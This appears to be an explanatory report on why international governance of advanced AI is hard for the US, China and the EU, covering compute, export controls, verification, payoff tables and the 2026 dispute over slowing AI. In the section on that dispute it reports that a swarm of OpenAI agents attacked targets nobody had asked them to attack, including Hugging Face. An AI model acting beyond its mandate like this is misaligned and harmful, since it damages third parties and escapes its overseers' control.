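# Why international governance of advanced AI is hard when major powers have divergent interests and suspect each other of cyber espionage

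## What an agreement on advanced AI would cover and who would have to keep it

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the promises states make to one another about how they, and the companies subject to their laws, build and use AI. The United States and China lead in building the most capable systems, and so far they have promised each other very little. VOA reported that after a summit in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a direct line for warnings about dangerous AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said this may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Both governments see AI as a strategic advantage, and each accuses the other of hacking.

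### What there is to govern

An agreement on advanced AI would mainly cover frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The capability needed to count as frontier rises quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, with a score of about 126. The smallest version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 140.

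Developers train a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for months in large data centres. The chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and perhaps 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, though it marks the second figure as speculative.

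The chips are very hard to obtain because only a few companies can make them or the machines they require. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit) and found that it had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of that capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, only ASML, in the Netherlands, has ever built one. A spy who stole a chip's design would still need the factory and the machine to make it. China's SMIC is trying to do without TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, but according to *Why America Wins* it remains far behind, with lower yields and worse performance.

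Weights are different because they are a file. A thief can copy them in full, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that after an open release the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. A later treaty could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

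A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic, an American laboratory, accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models on a large scale and of exploiting loopholes in US export controls on AI chips. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports similar complaints from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but says distillation probably explains only part of Chinese laboratories' progress, since they publish technical reports containing genuine innovations.

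### Four meanings of "governance"

Diplomats and researchers use the one word for four kinds of arrangement, which ask for very different amounts of trust.

Sharing information is the least demanding commitment, and the planned US-China incident line is an example. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before one tells the other. A state that sends warnings and gets none back is not much worse off, but it has to trust the recipient not to exploit what it learns. Triolo expected the line's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

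Common standards, such as an agreed way to test a model for dangerous abilities, require little more, because each state applies them at home and gets some benefit whatever the others do. They would also settle some arguments about how capable a model is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the tests DeepSeek had selected, it looked about as good as American models only two months old.

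Limits on development or use are much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test each new frontier model for how far it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. A state that obeys such a rule alone may fall behind its rival, and may gain little safety because terrorists could use the rival's model instead.

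Choosing the limit is also hard, because a ceiling on training compute would quickly go out of date. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 145 to GPT-4's 126. Baker and colleagues concede that even a rule that can be checked perfectly needs a separate analysis of whether it serves its purpose.

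Checks on those limits, which arms-control specialists call verification, are meant to reduce the need for trust. They have to establish that a state's declarations are true and that it has no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do this for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, though many of the tools don't yet exist or lack serious testing. But the checks themselves also require trust, because they bring a rival's inspectors or instruments close to the models, data and code that a state worried about espionage wants to protect.

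### Three unequal parties

The United States has the leading laboratories (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), the main chip designers and most of the hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. According to Stanford HAI, the country hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other.

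China has capable engineers but too few chips. Its AI developers include large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Most of them publish the weights of their best models, which DW links to US curbs on high-end chips. Publishing the weights has made the models popular abroad but earned little money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of that of OpenAI and Anthropic. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that electricity is of limited use without advanced chips and memory. She also doubts the supposed drain of talent back to China. Of the Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87% were still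 at US institutions in 2025.

Governments would sign an agreement, but companies would have to carry it out, so the number of companies matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. Beijing would have many more developers to watch than Washington, though it also has more direct means of controlling them.

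The European Union is a minor builder of frontier models, but it has strong leverage through ASML and through its market of about 450 million people, where the binding AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell there. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is classified by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Epoch AI estimates that several strong Chinese open models of late 2025, including Kimi K2 Thinking, used less than half that much training compute.

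Estimates of each country's share of compute are uncertain. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI, gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the EU under 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts electrical power in Epoch's data and gets 11% for China. MUFG's shares imply that the United States has five times as much compute as China, whereas 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one. Epoch's totals for China leave out smuggled chips (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*, 2026) and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*). Before negotiators could set a limit on compute, they would have to agree on what to count.

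### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the earlier American model that performs about as well. CAISI's version measures performance with a statistical method used for school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits both to the results so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

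Epoch AI publishes several estimates. One compares Chinese with American models, and another compares open with closed models on the general index. A third, in its *Open-weight models*, covers only hacking skill. The Chinese and open categories overlap, since Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but they are not the same.

| Estimate | What it compares | What the tests cover | Gap |
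|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, models to December 2025 | Chinese models with the US frontier since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models with best closed models | General index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
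| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. On the usual reading of such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The ratings measure what users like and don't show how many months apart the models are.

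The strongest challenge to the table is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported. But a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was far behind the best American models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control in 41 attempts to break into browser software, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In December, 80,000 Hours still put the general gap at six and a half months,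 across dozens of tests. About half a year seems the best single estimate of the gap in general ability, though the gap in individual skills can be much larger or smaller.

The figure matters politically because American advocates of caution treat the lead as the length of time the US could slow down without falling behind. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". She complains that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

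### Nobody to enforce it

No world authority could make these parties keep an agreement. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions on a state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed the Council resolution calling on it to comply. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe, but it has no power to stop a training run in the United States or China.

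Each state therefore has to see more value in keeping the agreement than in breaking it. Roughly, a purely self-interested state will keep it as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *g*, where *g* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance that the other states notice, and *L* is the loss if they do, including the end of their own restraint. For an incident line, *g* is small. For a limit on frontier training, it may be very large, because the American lead is about half a year, and a secret project that went unnoticed for that long could erase or double it. Good checks raise *p*, but they have to catch cheating within months to be of much use.

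Anyone who negotiates or judges such an agreement has to start with what each power wants, because that determines how large *g* and *L* are. Next, they have to consider which forum to use and whether China would take part in earnest alongside Europe and the United States. They then have to consider the espionage record, including the promise on commercial hacking that Washington and Beijing made in 2015, and how suspicion of spying affects the bargain. The design of checks and the choice of a first promise depend on all of these.

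## What the United States, China and the European Union each want

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI, while China wants to close the gap and objects to anything that would hold it back. The European Union wants enforceable rules and less dependence on American and Chinese technology. All three also fear some of the same disasters, and those fears are the most likely basis for an agreement.

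### The United States wants to stay ahead

The Trump administration set out its aims in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It described AI as a race that the United States must win and set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. It planned to remove rules that slow American developers, build data centres and power plants faster, and persuade allies to buy American AI. It also planned to enforce export controls more strictly and resist Chinese influence in the international bodies that set technical standards.

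The plan includes some safety work. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would check frontier models for national-security risks, and federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, to make it harder to order the parts of a dangerous virus. The United States can take these measures alone, but the administration objects to any authority above the state. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

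The United States is willing to discuss shared dangers with China as long as its own lead in AI isn't part of the discussion. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that their interests "will not always coincide".

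The administration also has economic reasons to avoid a slowdown. Random Length News' *Whoever Wins AI* (2026), an opinion article hostile to both Trump and the AI industry, cites estimates that AI accounts for about half of the S&P 500's growth in 2026. Bessent has promised that AI will bring down inflation and fix the budget deficit, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *AI科企巨頭齊呼籲發展減速*. A limit on frontier training would threaten those hopes even if China fully complied.

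These positions could change. Congress was divided over AI regulation in September, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and the Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Beijing therefore has to consider whether an American promise would survive the next election, and Washington has no simple way to reassure it.

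### China wants room to develop

China's government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the American plan. Its principles include respecting national sovereignty, emphasizing development, and keeping AI safe and controllable. They build on an October 2023 initiative in which Beijing said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed using technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

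In practice, the right to develop largely means access to chips. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The talks made little progress because the delegations had come to discuss different things.

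The same principle wins China support among poorer countries. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Beijing offered them training and help with infrastructure, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc muốn hỗ trợ các nước tại nam bán cầu*, relaying a South China Morning Post report. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued there that governance shouldn't begin with tight regulation, because countries need room to enter the AI economy first. A country with no frontier developers loses little if the leading countries slow down, but their rules may hurt it badly if they also make AI expensive or hard to get.

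China's government also says it fears that the world could lose control of AI. Premier Li Qiang warned that this could happen if governments regulate too slowly, as The Standard reported in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI safety framework. According to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, the new version covers AI agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said the Chinese government and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have more in common than people assume.

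That may be right about the technical risks, but "controllable" has a second meaning in China, where the Communist Party also wants AI to stay within political limits set by the state. American negotiators could readily agree that humans must be able to shut a system down, but they would reject any wording that seemed to endorse censorship. An agreement on human control would therefore have to specify which kind of control it covers.

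### The European Union wants rules and less dependence

The EU has set out its aims mainly in a law, the AI Act. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers foreign developers, so the EU can already require from them some of what an international agreement might contain.

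The EU has also begun to worry that its rules will leave it further behind. It has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by sixteen months to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models remain in place, so the delay matters less for international governance than it might seem. But it shows that the EU will give up some caution for competitiveness, and Washington and Beijing can both cite the delay when they ask it to give up more.

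The EU also worries about depending on foreign technology. In 2025 the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Since Nvidia dominates the supply of those chips, the first gigafactories would probably deepen Europe's dependence on American hardware while reducing its dependence on American cloud companies. Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, but the Dutch government, not Brussels, decides whether to license exports of its machines. The Commission therefore can't offer them to China, or promise Washington to withhold them, without Dutch agreement.

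Europe is closer to the United States and China on the pace of AI development than its reputation for regulation suggests. When American executives proposed a slowdown in September, European governments replied that halting AI was not an option, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Although the executives hadn't proposed a halt, the reply suggests that a power with few frontier models of its own can be just as afraid of falling behind.

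### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

The dispute began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would give researchers time to reduce the risk greatly.

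He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, noted that the global talks might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

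The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *狠踩大陸AI發展？* that Amodei warned that if democracies held back and China then broke the arrangement, China's AI could become strong enough to give it geopolitical dominance. He therefore wanted democracies to keep their lead while they slowed down. His conditions were that they sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, act against unauthorised distillation, and guard their model weights against theft.

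Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call for pacing. In a statement covered by The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said pacing did not mean stopping and companies could begin without waiting for new laws. He most clearly needed government for international coordination.

Trump rejected CEOs' calls to slow AI development, telling reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax" and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly including China, as Mint reported in *AI development pace debate grows*. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from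 tech leaders* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance found it odd that leading companies were begging for regulation and compared their request to a Trojan horse, HK01 reported. Some smaller companies share his suspicion, since large companies can more easily afford to comply.

Beijing's reply was sharp but not a complete refusal. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* noted that he didn't directly address the proposals to slow down. The state-backed newspaper Global Times went further, calling Amodei's essay a Cold War script. It said the plan was to stifle China's progress, widen the gap, and only then offer Beijing conditional talks.

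Trump said a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media said it was meant to contain China. They were objecting to different parts of the same package. An American slowdown alone would let China catch up, but combined with tight chip controls it might keep the gap where it was. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Haber.ba that China sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's advantage and is "definitely not ready" to accept one on American companies' terms.

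Amodei and Altman both returned to the subject on 30 November and were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) noted that smaller research projects would continue and recover some of the lost time.

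Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead suggested evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes the two men as also thinking it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

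Either rule would be hard to extend to China. A waiting period starts when a model is ready, so an outsider would have to know when that was. Perplexity scores are comparable only when everyone uses the same test text and counts it the same way, so the two countries would need a shared test that neither could train on in advance.

In early December, several senior Chinese experts discussed the essays at a forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Free Press Journal. "Development is paramount", said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation,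 and called for mandatory incident reporting.

These men advise the government but don't speak for it, and they disagreed with Amodei less than the headlines suggested. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. He said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, and preferred continuous monitoring to a general slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both countries might therefore support a rule that covers only self-improving systems, but they probably would not support one on the overall pace of AI development.

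The White House has moved a little in the same direction. Officials met six technology companies on 3 December, and the companies promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Trump evidently accepts some oversight, provided it is voluntary and American and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

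### Export controls are the sharpest clash

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds. The policy is meant to slow Chinese AI, or at least its military uses, by limiting compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei made the usual case for the policy, that it keeps democracies ahead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, he saw this as a reason for stronger controls, since the same efficiency with more chips would produce still better models.

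Critics question the premise behind the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) will gain a lasting strategic advantage. If that belief is wrong, the controls benefit Washington less than it thinks, while also making China hostile to any American proposal on AI safety.

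US policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case instead of nearly always refusing them, and capped the total at half of Nvidia's sales to American customers. It did not ask for any promise about AI safety in return.

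A US rule of 16 November 2026 moved the dispute to overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent chips that they can't import. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip curbs and the scandal over an alleged Chinese spy and Nvidia's chief executive were in the background of the meeting. Xi spoke of managing differences. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the things that could test the two countries' détente.

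China's minister of state security has been blunter about the controls in general. In September he wrote that some countries were using "national security" as a cover for restricting others' access to advanced technology. He added that China had responded by developing its own processors, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. That response weakens the controls as a bargaining tool, because the closer Chinese chips come to American ones, the less Beijing will give up to have the controls lifted.

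One proposal is for Washington to ease export controls on chips in return for a commitment from Beijing to stronger safety measures. Each side would get what it most wants from the other. In Geneva, Chinese negotiators asked for relief from the controls, and Washington has few other concessions large enough to make China accept burdensome limits on its own developers. A trade would also weaken the complaint that American safety proposals are just containment. If Washington delivered the chips in instalments, it could stop when China broke its word, so China would lose more by cheating.

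Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should reject any such deal. He prefers narrow talks on extreme risks, starting with how to test for them, because managing those risks is in both countries' interest anyway. The Shanghai AI Lab has already built its own tests for extreme risks without receiving chips in return. If Washington started trading chips for such work, Beijing would have a reason to withhold it until Washington offered more.

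China could also abandon its safety promises in a day, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the chips it had already received would keep working for years. More chips would also shrink the lead that many Americans regard as their margin of safety. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce these problems, but only if Washington could tell whether China was complying before sending the next batch. Until such checks exist, the case against the trade is stronger. The H200 sales have already weakened Washington's position by showing that it will sell some of the chips for money.

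### Two ways to see the race

A simple game from economics shows why both governments might keep racing even if both would prefer to slow down. Suppose each chooses once whether to restrain its frontier development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are the values each places on the result, with the American figure first. Only their order and relative size matter.

| If the danger seems low | China restrains | China races |
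|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at RAND applied the idea to AI in 2025, and according to HK01 they concluded that the two countries will be stuck in it as long as both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

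Now suppose both governments think an unrestrained race could end in disaster. Mutual restraint is then worth more, say 6, because it also avoids that risk.

| If the danger seems high | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government that races against a restrained rival still gets 5, but it gets 6 if it also shows restraint. Each government now does best by matching the other, so both hold back if they expect restraint and race if they expect a race. Once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

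Trust can now make a difference. If Washington believes China will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* to Washington on average, and racing is worth 5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Restraint is better when 6*q* > 1 + 4*q*, or when *q* is more than one half. If mutual restraint were worth 9, Washington would need only a little more than a one-in-five chance that China would restrain itself. In the low-danger table, no amount of trust is enough, because 3*q* is always less than 1 + 4*q*.

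Which payoff table applies to each government therefore depends on how high it believes the danger is, and the two may disagree. If Beijing believes the danger is high and Washington believes it is low, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing can predict this, so it will race too, because its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. Both will also race if both privately fear disaster but each mistakenly thinks it more likely than not that the other doesn't.

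Trump's preferences, judging by his public statements, fit the low-danger table, while Amodei's fit the high-danger one. China's government seems to be somewhere in between, since it puts development first but takes loss of control seriously in its own documents. HK01 quoted Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, as saying that neither side appeared to have a reason to limit its own industry unless the other moved first. Both tables can explain this, because the first mover would be exploited in the low-danger table, and might be followed in the high-danger one but can't count on it.

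American companies face a similar problem among themselves. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI complained it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Congress could solve that by passing one law for all of them, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

The tables leave out several things that matter in a negotiation. They treat the two countries as equals, but mutual restraint today would freeze an American lead of about half a year. If Beijing valued a frozen gap at less than 1, it would prefer the race even to an agreement that both sides kept, and Washington would have to offer something else, such as chips. The prize of 5 for racing alone is also an assumption. If being first brings less than its advocates expect, as The Cairo Review suggests, and the prize falls below 3, even the low-danger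 table stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Finally, the tables model a single choice, but governments that deal with each other for years can punish a broken promise.

### Where interests overlap

The three powers' interests overlap most where an accident or a third party would hurt all of them. A terrorist could use a Chinese model to attack the United States, or an American model to attack China, and Singer argues that neither government can contain such misuse alone. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger its own country as well as others. No one gains from a war that starts because a military AI system made a mistake. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Delegates at a Chinese defence conference in September 2026 warned that AI was shortening the time governments have to decide in a crisis, according to The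 Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*.

A shared fear makes agreement possible, but it does not determine how much each side will give up to reach one. Loss of control over AI is the hardest of these risks to agree on, because the most direct way to reduce it would be to slow the work that both governments see as a source of power.

| Issue | United States | China | European Union | Do interests overlap? |
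|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist misuse | Tests models for biological and hacking risks | Has begun testing for extreme risks | Requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| Loss of control | Bessent wants human judgment in command, but Trump calls fears of a takeover a hoax | Covers self-improving AI in its safety framework, but puts development first | Includes it among systemic risks | Partly: they disagree about how urgent it is |
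| Accidental war | Agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions | Made the same commitment | Leaves military AI outside the AI Act | Yes on nuclear decisions, less clearly on other weapons |
| Pace of frontier development | Wants to keep its lead | Wants to catch up | Fears falling further behind | No |
| Advanced chips | Restricts them and sells some under licence | Wants access and its own supply | Wants more capacity of its own | No |
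| International rules | Rejects central control by global bodies | Wants equal rights to develop and a leading role for the UN | Applies its own binding law to foreign companies | No |

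## Choosing the forum: two powers, three, or all states

The United States and China could write an agreement on their shared dangers by themselves, bring in the European Union, or negotiate with every state through the United Nations. Adding parties usually makes an agreement vaguer and slower to reach, but leaves fewer states free to ignore it.

### The United States and China alone

Some questions concern only these two governments, such as when to warn each other about a runaway AI agent. Their countries also have about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute, by MUFG's figures, and nearly all the frontier developers. The two governments can negotiate in private, and they don't need wording that 190 others would accept.

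The United States has kept the subject narrow. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that this moves the talks away from military and intelligence rivalry and towards a threat both sides can agree on. That makes a deal easier to reach, but a protocol aimed at non-state actors would not restrain either government.

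The format's main weakness is that it depends on two leaders. The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second round never took place, and the governments did not agree to resume until May 2026. No secretariat kept the work going in the meantime, and no third government could call the next meeting. Fudan University notes that Bessent also leads the economic negotiations with China. He can trade concessions in one area for gains in the other, but a quarrel over tariffs could hold up the talks on AI.

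Two-power talks also leave out countries whose help a larger deal would need. Taiwan fabricates the chips, the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory, and Britain has one of the strongest government testing institutes.

### Adding Europe

The United States, China and the EU have no standing three-way forum for AI. EU and Chinese officials discussed AI at their High-Level Digital Dialogue in September 2023, but the EU-China summit in Beijing in July 2025 produced a joint statement only on climate. European and Chinese officials also attended the larger AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and both sides endorsed the final texts. These contacts are useful but have produced no specific promises about frontier models.

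Europe has more influence through its laws. Every developer of general-purpose models in the EU market must give regulators technical documentation, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts to help it judge the risks. Without permission from Washington or Beijing, it can demand information from a developer, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order the developer to withdraw it from the market.

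The AI Act affects American companies more than Chinese ones. It exempts many openly released models from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and several strong Chinese models fall below the compute threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A three-way negotiation would therefore start with Europe holding more power over American developers than over Chinese ones, and Washington might see it as Europe and China against the United States.

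ASML gives Europe more leverage over China. The company has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one for a Chinese customer in 2018 but, under American pressure, let the licence lapse the next year. Since 2023 it has also required licences for some less advanced machines. Any lasting limit on compute would have to cover future chip production, so it would need Dutch cooperation. But using this leverage is expensive, because China provided over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

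ASML gives Europe less leverage over the United States. Its machines contain American parts, including light sources developed in San Diego, which give Washington a legal basis for restricting exports itself. Fudan University reports that in spring 2026 a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

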